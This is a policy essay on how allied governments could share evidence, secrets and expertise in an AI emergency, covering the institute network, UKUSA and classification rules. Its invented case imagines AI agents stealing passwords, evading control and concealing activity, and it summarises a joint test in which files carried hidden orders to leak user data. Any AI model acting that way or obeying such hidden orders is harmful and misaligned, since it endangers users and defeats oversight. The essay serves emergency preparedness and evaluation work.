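# Five Eyes, NATO and the AI institute network as ways to pool expertise in an AI emergency

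## What do allied governments need from one another in an AI emergency?

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and governments have only hours or days to judge what is happening. The most likely source is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models and sell access to them around the world, so the harm can reach several countries while most of the evidence stays in one. Allied governments would then have to pool what they know, and Five Eyes, NATO and the AI institute network might help them do it.

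The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the institute network) links government bodies that study and test AI models. Its members include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and counterparts in Japan and Singapore. UK AISI uses the network to share best practice, according to Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT, 2026).

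Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War, and its members routinely share secret reports.

NATO is a military alliance of 32 European and North American states, which have agreed to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. It has common rules for handling secrets, its own classified networks and a standing council of ambassadors who can meet at short notice.

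### An invented case

On a Tuesday morning, technicians at a British hospital supplier find AI agents in their network. The agents, programs that let a frontier model plan and carry out tasks by itself, have been copying passwords for six days. At midday, a port operator in the Netherlands finds accounts that none of its staff created. That night, a payments company in Japan notices its backup servers running jobs nobody ordered. On Tuesday, nobody can tell that the same American model is behind all three intrusions.

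The British government knows the model fairly well, because UK AISI tested an earlier version before its release, but it does not know what instructions these agents received. Dutch intelligence has a classified intercept of traffic between the port and a rented server abroad, but cannot tell what is generating the traffic. The Japanese have the best physical evidence, a disk full of messages that the agents wrote to one another, but think they are dealing with an ordinary criminal gang. In Washington, CAISI has a phone number for the developer. The developer has logs of what the model received and did, and its engineers have been arguing since Sunday over whether some odd usage means anything. No government knows whether a person is directing the agents, whether copies are running elsewhere, or whether shutting down the company's service would stop them.

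*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which players acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, lists what the American government should build for itself: the ability to detect and analyse AI risks, policymaking that can adapt quickly, and readiness to contain incidents. Both concern a single government. Several governments responding together face a further difficulty, because each holds a piece of evidence that makes little sense without the others.

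### Five needs

In this case, allied governments need five things from one another: access to the model and its logs; a way to share findings, including secret ones; enough qualified people and computing power; a joint assessment; and warnings to those who must act, including the public.

Without access to the model and its logs, investigators have only traces. They need the model to try to reproduce what the agents did, and the logs because a model may behave differently under test, a problem that RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* raises. Both belong to the developer. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments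 cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see. A reporting duty would help. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. That agency would presumably belong to the developer's own government, however, so if the developer were American, the British, Dutch and Japanese governments would still have to wait for Washington to share the information. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, acknowledged this dependence in October 2026 when he announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models: "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

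Sharing findings is difficult. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, ranks advance information and incident sharing second in importance among its priorities. According to the agenda, organisations now learn about failures, attack patterns and operational lessons in isolation and pass them on inconsistently, if at all. How widely to share is also disputed. In the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players had to choose between keeping threat intelligence within small, trusted groups of states and sharing it broadly, even with potential adversaries. A small group protects sources and keeps attackers from learning methods they could copy, but it also leaves out victims, including the one that has the disk in the invented case.

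Few people know how to respond to such an emergency, partly because the work has been so little practised. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on preventing a loss of control over AI but very little on what to do once a system is operating outside human control. Ordinary cyber responders could trace the stolen passwords, but RAND warns that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain such a system, and that containment depends on advances in technical AI safety. Specialists in that field are scarce, and on Wednesday morning three governments would be calling the same ones. The governments would also need computing power to run the model many times against copies of the affected systems. Wilkinson and colleagues estimate that the £100 million Britain gave its institute over two years at its founding is less than the major private labs spend in a week.

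Assessing incidents jointly can change governments' severity rating as well as their confidence in it. The severity scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* puts isolated incidents in real-world use at level 2 and several incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments at level 3. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. On Tuesday evening, each victim's government, looking only at its own case, would choose level 2. If the governments compared all three cases, they would choose level 3, or possibly level 4 if the messages on the Japanese disk showed the agents concealing their activity. They would still have to decide how to respond. RAND notes that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and players in its European exercises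 listed agreed thresholds among their priorities.

Even within one government, assessments can differ. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) called discoveries by AI companies about encryption, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". A joint statement by the NSA and two other US bodies said the AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported both statements. They are compatible, since the first is about the years ahead and the second is about the present, but a hospital's IT manager who read only one could misjudge how quickly to act.

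A warning can be useful without revealing everything. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that it was unclear whether the December statement referred to research that Anthropic, an American AI company, had just published. The NSA nonetheless gave operators of sensitive government networks instructions they could act on, telling them which encryption methods to find and remove. Allies can also issue public warnings together. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies jointly urged business leaders to act on AI-driven cyber risk. That was a general call to prepare, but a warning during an emergency has to name a specific action, often while the evidence for it is still secret.

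### How secrets move between governments

A classified report has a level that reflects the damage its disclosure could do. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the Dutch would probably put their intercept at the equivalent of Secret or above. To read it, a person needs a security clearance, which is a government's decision, after vetting, that they may see secrets up to a given level. An engineer at UK AISI with clearance for Secret may not open a Top Secret file, however much she could contribute. Under the "need to know" rule, even people with the right clearance may see only what their work requires. The engineer may read how the agents behave, but not the name of the person at the server company who is helping the Dutch.

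Two further rules limit who can see the report. Originator control means that whoever produced a secret decides who else may see it, so British officials who have read the Dutch intercept must ask the Dutch before passing any of it to Japan. A release marking is a label listing the countries allowed to see a document. If the Dutch mark theirs for Britain and the United States, a Japanese liaison officer in London may not read it. *ICD 710*, an archived directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, treats classification and circulation as separate decisions. The originator makes both, and must choose the lowest classification level and the least restrictive controls that apply.

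When time is short, the most important tool is the tear-line, a less secret version of a report written for people without the full clearance. In the invented case, it might read: "Agents using this model log in with stolen administrator passwords. Reset them tonight." It would not mention the intercept. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, requires threat reports under originator control to come with a tear-line, except for certain categories such as finished analyses that draw on all sources. If someone requests a new tear-line, the originating agency generally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if the request is urgent. The agency may leave out its sources and any foreign material that came with restrictions. It may also refuse, with reasons, and the requester can appeal.

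ODNI's 24-hour limit applies to imminent threats to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure, so an allied request on behalf of a Dutch port may not qualify. Any release abroad must also comply with a separate disclosure policy. The same agencies can move faster when they choose to, since ODNI tells them to prepare tear-lines on imminent threats as soon as they recognise them.

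### What past crises suggest about speed and preparation

Wilkinson and colleagues describe several forms an AI-driven crisis could take. Cascading AI failures might freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons might cross a red line and provoke a deadly response, or a model's failure might show that people had less control than they assumed. They borrow three categories of cause from the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction, and systemic risks such as dependence on a few providers. They expect one kind of failure to lead to others, as when a cyberattack sets off a market panic. In the invented case, nobody can say on the first day whether the cause is malicious use or malfunction, so governments don't know whether to hunt for a culprit or help engineers contain a fault.

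They mainly argue that a crisis may open a narrow window for international rules that are politically impossible today. To see what helps governments use such a window, they compare three earlier crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries moved quickly because they already had emergency powers and a shared understanding of how the trouble was spreading. In the COVID-19 pandemic, having an international institution was evidently not enough. The World Health Organization raised the alarm in January 2020, but it could not enforce anything, governments fought over blame, and national responses diverged.

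The closest parallel to the invented case is WannaCry, the ransomware that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Some British hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Companies and the newly founded National Cyber Security Centre shared information informally, which Wilkinson and colleagues say helped speed up the response. By evening an independent researcher, using no classified information, had halted the spread by buying a domain name. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months before the attack. An urgent tear-line would have come too late if it had taken the full 24 hours allowed.

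From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis response works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring are already in place. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they chose three crises for their contrasts and judge success largely by the reforms that followed. Those reforms reveal little about the first 48 hours of a response. The practical advice still seems sound. They recommend giving AI institutes a formal crisis mandate, agreeing in advance on the conditions that trigger emergency powers, and setting up rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries. They would house those teams in the institute network and build on existing circles of trust such as Five Eyes.

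### The case for using the alliances

The case for giving Five Eyes or NATO a leading role in an AI emergency depends on five claims. The first, that the evidence governments lack is secret, matters most, because clearances and secure networks are of limited use if it is not.

1. Secrecy is what holds back allied analysis. The Dutch intercept fits this claim. The developer's logs do not, since what keeps them from the investigators is a company's control over its own data, and WannaCry is a further reason for doubt.

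2. Alliance channels can carry AI findings. Governments clearly intend them to. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to improve information-sharing on AI security, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the official text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Passing on a written report is a modest test, however. Investigators might also need to move huge logs, or give a partner's experts a way to run the model.

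3. The right experts can be brought inside. Many of them work for the developers, for universities or for civilian institutes, and some are citizens of countries outside the alliance in question. They would need clearances and somewhere secure to work, within days.

4. The countries that matter are members. Britain belongs to all three bodies. The Netherlands is in NATO but not Five Eyes. Japan, which has the disk, belongs to neither alliance and would have to rely on the institute network or on separate agreements.

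5. The framing does not distort the analysis. Treating a problem as a matter of security can unlock resources: Wilkinson and colleagues note that British policymakers did this with COVID-19 and could then deploy means that were otherwise unavailable. Intelligence and military staff are also trained to look for an adversary, and in the invented case there may not be one.

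## What can the civilian institute network do in a crisis?

The institute network is the only one of the three bodies made up of people who test AI models for a living. In an AI emergency, they could contribute their skill, their shared software and some experience in checking one another's results. However, the network's public documents give it no emergency role and contain no procedure for members to pass on secret findings.

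### From safety to measurement

The network grew out of an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union announced that they wanted to create the network and listed steps that cooperation "may include". Two of the suggested steps would help in an emergency: sharing information about what models can do, and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. The statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms, as the Washington think tank CSIS observed in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

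The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement but did not join. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists what the members agreed to work on: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and inclusion and information-sharing. Incident monitoring was no longer on the list. At the same time, Washington announced a separate, purely American task force to test models for national security risks, with experts from the Defense Department and the NSA. The testing most likely to produce secrets therefore began outside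 the network.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, gave the network its present name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The membership and the shared work on how to test models stayed the same, but the network dropped the word "safety" and any mention of mitigations (ways to reduce a risk), which the members' 2024 mission statement had put alongside the risks. In an emergency, governments would want mitigations at least as much as measurements.

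The new name fits an American pattern. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it later did the same to the institute's industry consortium. NIST also promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests and to "counter authoritarian influence".

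Members tend to meet every few months, often alongside a summit or a research conference. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) records that, after San Francisco, they met in Paris in February 2025 and in Vancouver that July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they met in Seoul in July 2026, compared testing tools and agreed to work on AI agents next. Meeting this often is sensible for people writing guidance together, but it is far too slow for the Tuesday of the invented case.

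### Three joint tests

Members have published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Llama 3.1 405B | School arithmetic, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Japan, Singapore, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking exercises |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Undisclosed | Agents faced with fraud, data leaks and hacking exercises |

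In the November 2024 exercise, three competent teams put the same arithmetic questions to Llama and got different results. Singapore recorded 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams then exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On the reading test, the American team spent longer refining its instructions to the model and recorded a score more than nine points above the British team's.

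A similar disagreement in an emergency could be serious. British testers might report that a model cannot break into a port's network while American testers report that it can, because the Americans gave it better instructions. The network's experts have learned to look for such errors, but they learned in weekly meetings over two months, using a model that anyone could download, when no one was waiting for the result.

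For the February 2025 exercise, members agreed on their instructions in advance and ran the hacking exercises in Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this preparation with speeding up the review. Shared software may be the most useful thing the network could offer in an emergency, because a team in Tokyo could repeat a British test without working out how the British had set it up. Members also found that when they used AI models to grade other models' answers, the grades differed from those of human reviewers in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

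The July 2025 exercise came closest to the invented case, because it tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents built on two models received simulated tools and tasks in nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden order, such as to send the user's private data to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the criminal request or did not carry out the hidden order.

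UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents passed only about 40% of the time in English. Even in their best languages, one model passed about 57% of the time and the other 35%. AI graders disagreed with human reviewers about 23% or 28% of the time, depending on the grader, and were too lenient in most languages. The Japanese disk may hold thousands of messages between agents. Investigators could use an AI model to sort them, but on this evidence they could not trust it to decide which were dangerous.

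These numbers come from a small set of tasks with fake tools, and from models that are now more than a year old. The participants cared more about method than results. In the hacking exercises, Australia, Britain and the EU's AI Office ran the agents, while teams from five members, including Canada, Kenya and South Korea, read the transcripts. Those teams found that faults in the test machines had affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may understate the agents' abilities. An emergency team could split its work in the same way. However, the list of participants does not include the United States, which has the closest ties to most of the leading developers.

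A year later, the members completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside organisations that run existing automated tests. Some of its advice would help investigators, such as keeping complete logs, recording exactly which version of a model was tested and watching for signs that a model has noticed the test. But it leaves out nearly everything the three governments in the invented case would want to know. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human wrongdoer, tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) or the interpretation of results. The members explain that they began with the tests that new evaluators are likely to run first. That is reasonable for a guide, but it means they have agreed less about the methods that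 would be most needed in an emergency.

### No public duty to notify

To act within days, the members would need a duty to notify one another, a contact point staffed day and night, a secure channel and a rule for handling secret findings. None of these appears in the Seoul Statement, the San Francisco fact sheet, the San Diego announcement or *Best Practice*. The governments may have private arrangements, and officials who have worked together for two years presumably have one another's phone numbers. But personal contacts are a poor substitute for a duty officer, because an official may be unreachable at night or have changed jobs.

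Members of the network have not settled what to share. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed the question as still under discussion. Canada's institute has since proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry, ISED. It would give different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to a model's developers. Methods for defeating a model's safeguards, for example, "could be securely transmitted" to members of the network, but the paper does not name a system for doing so.

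### What should Britain and America share?

Deciding what to share is hardest for the UK and US institutes, which know the most. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a method. She starts with information that would be useful to the network's other members, then asks whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak would help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one. She uses the answers to sort the information into three categories.

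- "No Brainers" carry little risk, and the institutes should share them by default. Definitions of an AI incident are an example. Agreeing on what counts as an incident, and how much damage it must do, reveals nothing sensitive and would make a later international reporting system easier to build.
- The "Gray Area" calls for a decision in each case. It includes results of pre-release testing that an institute passes on after the model has gone on sale. Other members would learn a great deal from detailed results, but the developer might object.
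- "High Trust" information should stay out of the network by default, although the institutes might give it to particular allies. Thurnherr's examples include reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, because a detailed report could show a thief how to steal a model.

Thurnherr's reasons for holding information back are practical. Much of what the institutes know comes from companies that cooperate voluntarily, and a company may stop cooperating if its secrets are shared with ten governments. Each new recipient also makes a leak more likely, and criminals can use the same methods that testers use to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. She concedes that losing companies' cooperation would be less of a concern if governments gained the power to compel disclosure.

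Thurnherr's framework is persuasive for routine work but awkward in an emergency, because it accounts for the harm from a leak but not the harm from delay. Access to an unreleased model and reports of a break-in at its developer both fall under "High Trust", and investigators may need both by the evening. The hypothetical case is a little easier because the model is already on sale, so UK AISI's results from testing the earlier version belong in the "Gray Area", and Britain could decide to send them to Japan. Thurnherr also allows for less detailed versions of sensitive incident reports, which are similar to tear-lines, but the network has no published deadline for producing them and no procedure for requesting them.

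### The British–American memorandum

For the most sensitive material, Thurnherr's proposal therefore depends on agreements between pairs of governments. The most important, a memorandum of understanding between the American and British institutes, is older than the network. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed it in April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes planned to hold at least one joint test on a publicly available model, explore staff exchanges and share information about AI systems' capabilities and risks. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that they would share access to models. In the invented case, the agreement would be London's most direct route to the developer.

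Both governments that signed the memorandum have since left office and both institutes have changed their names, but some of the work continues. The Llama exercise fulfilled the plan for a joint test on a public model, and *Best Practice* refers readers to a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on how to analyse the logs of AI tests. Investigators would need that skill once the developer handed over its own logs.

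Access to models appears to have survived the change of government less well than scientific cooperation did. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them safe to release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes how British ministers lobbied for an exception and won one in October. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) also covered the reversal. Britain would not have needed to lobby if the memorandum had given it a dependable right to test American models.

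### How the network scores on the five needs

**The network's access to the model and its logs is weak.** It has none of its own, so individual institutes get access from developers, and the joint tests relied heavily on models that anyone could download. In the hypothetical case, CAISI might obtain the logs, but no network rule would oblige it to tell Tokyo what they contained.

Members of the network can easily exchange test code and public results, and have done so repeatedly, but the network is poorly suited to sharing secrets. The Dutch intercept, for example, would be useless to them as a group, because the Netherlands is not a separate member (the European Union is) and there is no public procedure for the institutes to receive classified material together.

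**The network scores best on people and computing power, though with reservations.** NDTV Profit calls UK AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, and it began with the £100 million already mentioned. Seah and colleagues list about 70 contributors from nine members for the July 2025 exercise, which gives a rough idea of how many people the network can draw on. Many took part for their knowledge of particular languages or testing methods, and it is unclear how many have investigated a live intrusion.

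The public documents contain no commitment to lend staff in an emergency. The money announced at San Francisco, more than $11 million from governments and charities, was for research on AI-generated content. The network has not announced a common pool of computing power either, but one institute has often done the computing for the others. Singapore ran the February 2025 language tests in all ten languages, and Britain ran the hacking exercises. That could work in an emergency too, if the host institute was not already busy with its own country's crisis.

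The network could provide part of a joint assessment. If British and Japanese testers disagreed about whether the model could have written the messages on the disk, they would know how to find out why, and might do so in a day or two because they already have Inspect installed. They could help much less with judging severity or identifying who is behind an attack. In San Francisco, the network's members agreed that risk assessments should be comprehensive and involve many stakeholders, but no one could meet that standard by Wednesday morning. France's institute has since offered advice better suited to a crisis. According to UK AISI's summary, it suggests that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision their work will inform, then run light tests to see whether a deeper look is worthwhile.

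The network has no system for issuing warnings. It writes for evaluators, and a hospital's IT manager has no reason to read its publications. If the institutes discovered on Wednesday how the agents were getting in, each would have to take the finding to its national cyber security agency through its own channels, and the resulting warnings might conflict.

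## How does Five Eyes share secrets, and what has it done on AI?

Unlike the institute network, Five Eyes has a standing arrangement under which members send one another secret material without waiting for a request. However, its founding agreement concerns intercepted messages. In an AI emergency, much of the evidence would come from a developer's logs and from tests on a model, so the allies would need other ways to share it.

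### What the UKUSA agreement covers

Britain and the United States signed the founding agreement of Five Eyes, now called UKUSA, in March 1946. They extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. They published it only in 2010, and NSA's announcement of the release, *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), describes it as still the foundation of the two countries' cooperation in signals intelligence, which agencies gather by intercepting communications and other electronic signals.

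Two declassified texts set out the terms. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) is the draft that both sides approved four months before the signing. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a file of later papers, contains a revision that NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, informally agreed on by October 1956. The main terms barely changed between the draft and the revision.

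Under both texts, each side gives the other the products of six kinds of work on foreign communications: collecting messages, acquiring documents and equipment, analysing traffic patterns, breaking codes, decrypting and translating, and learning how other countries organise their communications. Under an appendix to the 1956 revision, the two agencies share everything from raw intercepts to finished reports "continuously, currently, and without request". They also tell each other about their priorities and facilities, including planned ones.

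The rules discourage each side from holding things back. One side can exclude a piece of work from the exchange only if the other agrees. It has more freedom to withhold methods, such as a new way of breaking a code, when its "special interests" require. But it must notify its partner and describe the method well enough to convey why it matters. The withholding side judges how much description is enough, so the rule depends on good faith. The rule would still be valuable in an AI emergency, because a British team that knew the Americans were withholding a technique could at least ask what they had found with it.

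The agreement treats anyone outside the United States and the Commonwealth as a third party, which would include the Dutch and the Japanese. Neither side may work with a third party on communications intelligence until the other has agreed, and it must then share whatever it learns. Both sides must also approve any third party that receives their intelligence. In the 1940s and 1950s, Commonwealth countries other than Britain had an in-between status. The Americans needed London's approval for any arrangement with Australia or New Zealand, but only had to hear London's views before making one with Canada.

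Another clause, which matters for AI companies, bars each government from passing this intelligence to anyone who will exploit it commercially unless the other consents. If the developer's engineers needed an intercept to work out what the agents were doing, they would presumably use it to stop an attack. But they would also learn how their product fails, which is commercially valuable, so a cautious lawyer might want to ask the other government first.

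Either side can end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

### Why test results fall outside it

The 1956 revision defines foreign communications mainly by who sends them. The definition covers messages from governments, armed forces, political parties and people acting for a foreign country, as well as messages from foreign nationals that may contain valuable information. Part of the definition is redacted.

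In the invented case, the traffic between the Dutch port and the rented server would probably meet the definition if a foreign criminal or spy were directing the agents. If nobody were directing them, it would be unclear whether the definition applied, because its drafters assumed that every message had a human sender. NSA and GCHQ would probably treat the traffic as foreign anyway because of the server's location.

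The developer's logs are an American company's own records, not communications intercepted by an agency, and UK AISI's test results are laboratory findings about a commercial product. Neither text obliges one Five Eyes government to give such records or findings to another.

There are two partial ways round this. One is that the agencies also exchange "collateral material", which is other information that helps them collect or interpret communications, provided that sharing it does not harm national interests. Suppose UK AISI had found that copies of the model abbreviate their messages to one another in a particular way. GCHQ might pass that on to help NSA read the traffic. But a finding that the model can break into port systems, though important to ports, would be of little use to a codebreaker.

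The second way round is a separate agreement, the General Security Agreement of 1961, under which Britain and the United States protect each other's classified information on any subject. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained the agreement through a lawsuit and describes it in *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). A government that receives classified information must protect it about as well as the sender does, use it only for the stated purpose and get the sender's approval before showing it to a third government. It must also respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets.

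That last condition could matter a good deal, because protecting companies' secrets is one of the main reasons institutes withhold test results. If Britain classified UK AISI's findings, it could send them to Washington under rules that already protect the developer's property. However, the agreement only protects information that a government has decided to share, and doesn't require governments to share it.

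An annex on contractors might let British officials brief the developer's London office without going through Washington. Classified material normally passes from government to government, but Britain may give it to an American-owned firm in Britain if the firm has a clearance that both countries recognise and British disclosure policy allows the release. However, the annex was written for firms with classified contracts, and both governments have changed the arrangements since 1961. Privacy International found references to amendments in 1983 and 1984, and to new arrangements between the two defence ministries in 2003.

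Five Eyes governments seem to accept that sharing AI findings requires separate agreements. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes one that Australia and Britain announced in May 2026, under which their AI institutes aim to share information on new capabilities and risks. This agreement would have been unnecessary if UKUSA already covered the subject. Five Eyes membership can still make such agreements easier to reach. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, promised to share information about model tests and results with Canada and pointed out that both countries belonged to Five Eyes, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet.

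### How a report reaches an ally

Suppose that on Tuesday night the NSA intercepts messages between the rented server and a second server in another country. The messages contain stolen passwords and instructions for using them. The current sharing rules are secret, but the declassified papers and the American directives on classification show roughly what would happen next.

Under the 1956 terms, GCHQ receives raw intercepts as well as finished reports, so it may get messages before anyone at NSA has worked out what they mean. Its own analysts could start work on them the same night.

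When an NSA analyst writes a report, she gives it a classification level, probably Top Secret, and a release marking. In American markings, "FVEY" means all five countries, and three-letter codes such as GBR and NZL limit release to particular countries. The name Five Eyes began as shorthand for such a marking. If she marks the report for Americans only, someone at NSA must change the marking or write another version before a British analyst can see it.

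**Some of the contents may need a separate review.** Say the analyst has added a paragraph from Dutch intelligence and another from the developer's logs, which CAISI obtained that afternoon. NSA must ask the Dutch before it shows their paragraph to anyone else. An official responsible for disclosure to foreign governments would have to decide whether to share the logs, and the developer may have provided them on the understanding that they would stay in Washington. A sensible analyst would write two reports, so that the intercept could go out that night and the rest could follow when the permissions arrived.

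**The report crosses a secure network to GCHQ.** There it reaches an analyst who has the right clearance and needs it for their work. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) already limited such reports to people who needed them for their duties and had gone through "indoctrination", a formal briefing on the secrecy rules.

**The British analyst then has to get help.** She can see that the messages look machine-written, but she has never tested a frontier model. The engineer at UK AISI who has tested this one may lack the clearance and briefing to read the report, and the investigators in Tokyo may not see it without NSA's permission. The report has passed quickly between two governments but has not reached the engineer a few miles away who could explain it.

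The victims need only a tear-line, a version of the intelligence that leaves out how it was obtained. The idea goes back at least to the 1956 rules, which let officials send the least sensitive intelligence unencrypted if the need was urgent and they had no secure link. Wherever possible, they had to word it as an operational order so that nobody could trace it to an intercept.

Easy sharing also spreads mistakes. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar, about whom Canada produced inaccurate intelligence that later reached the United States. The Americans detained him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where his captors tortured him. A similar error, with less brutal results, could easily occur in an AI emergency. If the NSA's first report wrongly attributed the agents to a foreign intelligence service, four allies might repeat it to their ministers before anyone had looked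 at the developer's logs. The governments would then appear to agree, though all of them were relying on one analyst's guess.

### Shared networks and staff

The partners have long had their own secure links. An appendix to the 1956 revision calls for "exclusive and readily extensible telecommunications" between the agencies and their outlying stations, so that intercepts and reports can move quickly. The five navies also set communications standards through a joint organisation. Little is publicly known about the capacity of today's intelligence networks, including whether they could carry a developer's logs, which may be far larger than any written report.

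The agencies also post staff to each other. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of 1946 and 1948 Appendices* shows that Britain and America were already keeping liaison staff at each other's agencies in the 1940s. By 1956, each country accredited senior liaison officers to the other's intelligence board, and the directors of NSA and GCHQ also appointed specialist liaison staff for their own needs. The arrangement for specialists would suit an AI emergency, since a director could in theory send someone who understands language models across the Atlantic without asking a committee.

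Some sites have been joint from the start, including the base that Australia and the United States run at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs. The Americans use it to control satellites that can intercept mobile phone calls and radio. In 1998 the two governments extended the arrangement for ten years, after which it was to continue until one of them ended it.

Staff who work side by side can settle in conversation what might otherwise take formal requests. The officials who revised UKUSA in 1956 seem to have understood this. They left technical matters to the two directors and agreed not to "over-formalise" them, preferring to keep using direct signals and letters. None of the institute network's documents provides for anything comparable.

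But these links connect people who intercept and analyse communications. There is no public sign that Five Eyes agencies exchange people who test frontier models, or that the AI institutes post staff to one another's offices. If the engineer from UK AISI needed to work beside CAISI's testers on Wednesday, the two governments would have to make a new arrangement or extend an existing one.

### When members stop sharing

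In 1985, New Zealand's government refused a visit by an American warship because Washington would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. In response, the United States cut back the intelligence it sent to Wellington. New Zealand remained in the partnership and its signals intelligence agency kept working with the others, but the dispute about ships had reduced the intelligence it received on other subjects.

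In August 2025, American news organisations reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had told agencies not to share material about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with foreign governments, including the other four Five Eyes members. Such an order is easy to carry out, because analysts can mark their reports for Americans only. Allies may not know how much they are missing.

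Allies can also withhold intelligence from the United States. According to press reports in November 2025, Britain had suspended sharing some intelligence about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. The American military had been attacking such boats, and British officials reportedly considered the attacks illegal and did not want to contribute to them. The British government declined to comment, and Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called the story false.

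If the Caribbean reports are right, they are the most relevant to an AI emergency, because Britain was worried about how its ally would use the information. Suppose GCHQ located the rented server in a data centre that also held a hospital's records. British officials might hesitate to give the address to an ally that was likely to knock the whole building offline. The 1961 agreement allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was given, but this offers little protection if the two governments disagree about what that purpose allows.

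The American restriction is also worrying because Washington could keep sending an ally thousands of reports a week while withholding everything on a single subject. Frontier AI is an obvious candidate. The models are commercially valuable, American officials regard them as strategically important, and in 2026 Britain had to lobby for an exception before it could test new ones.

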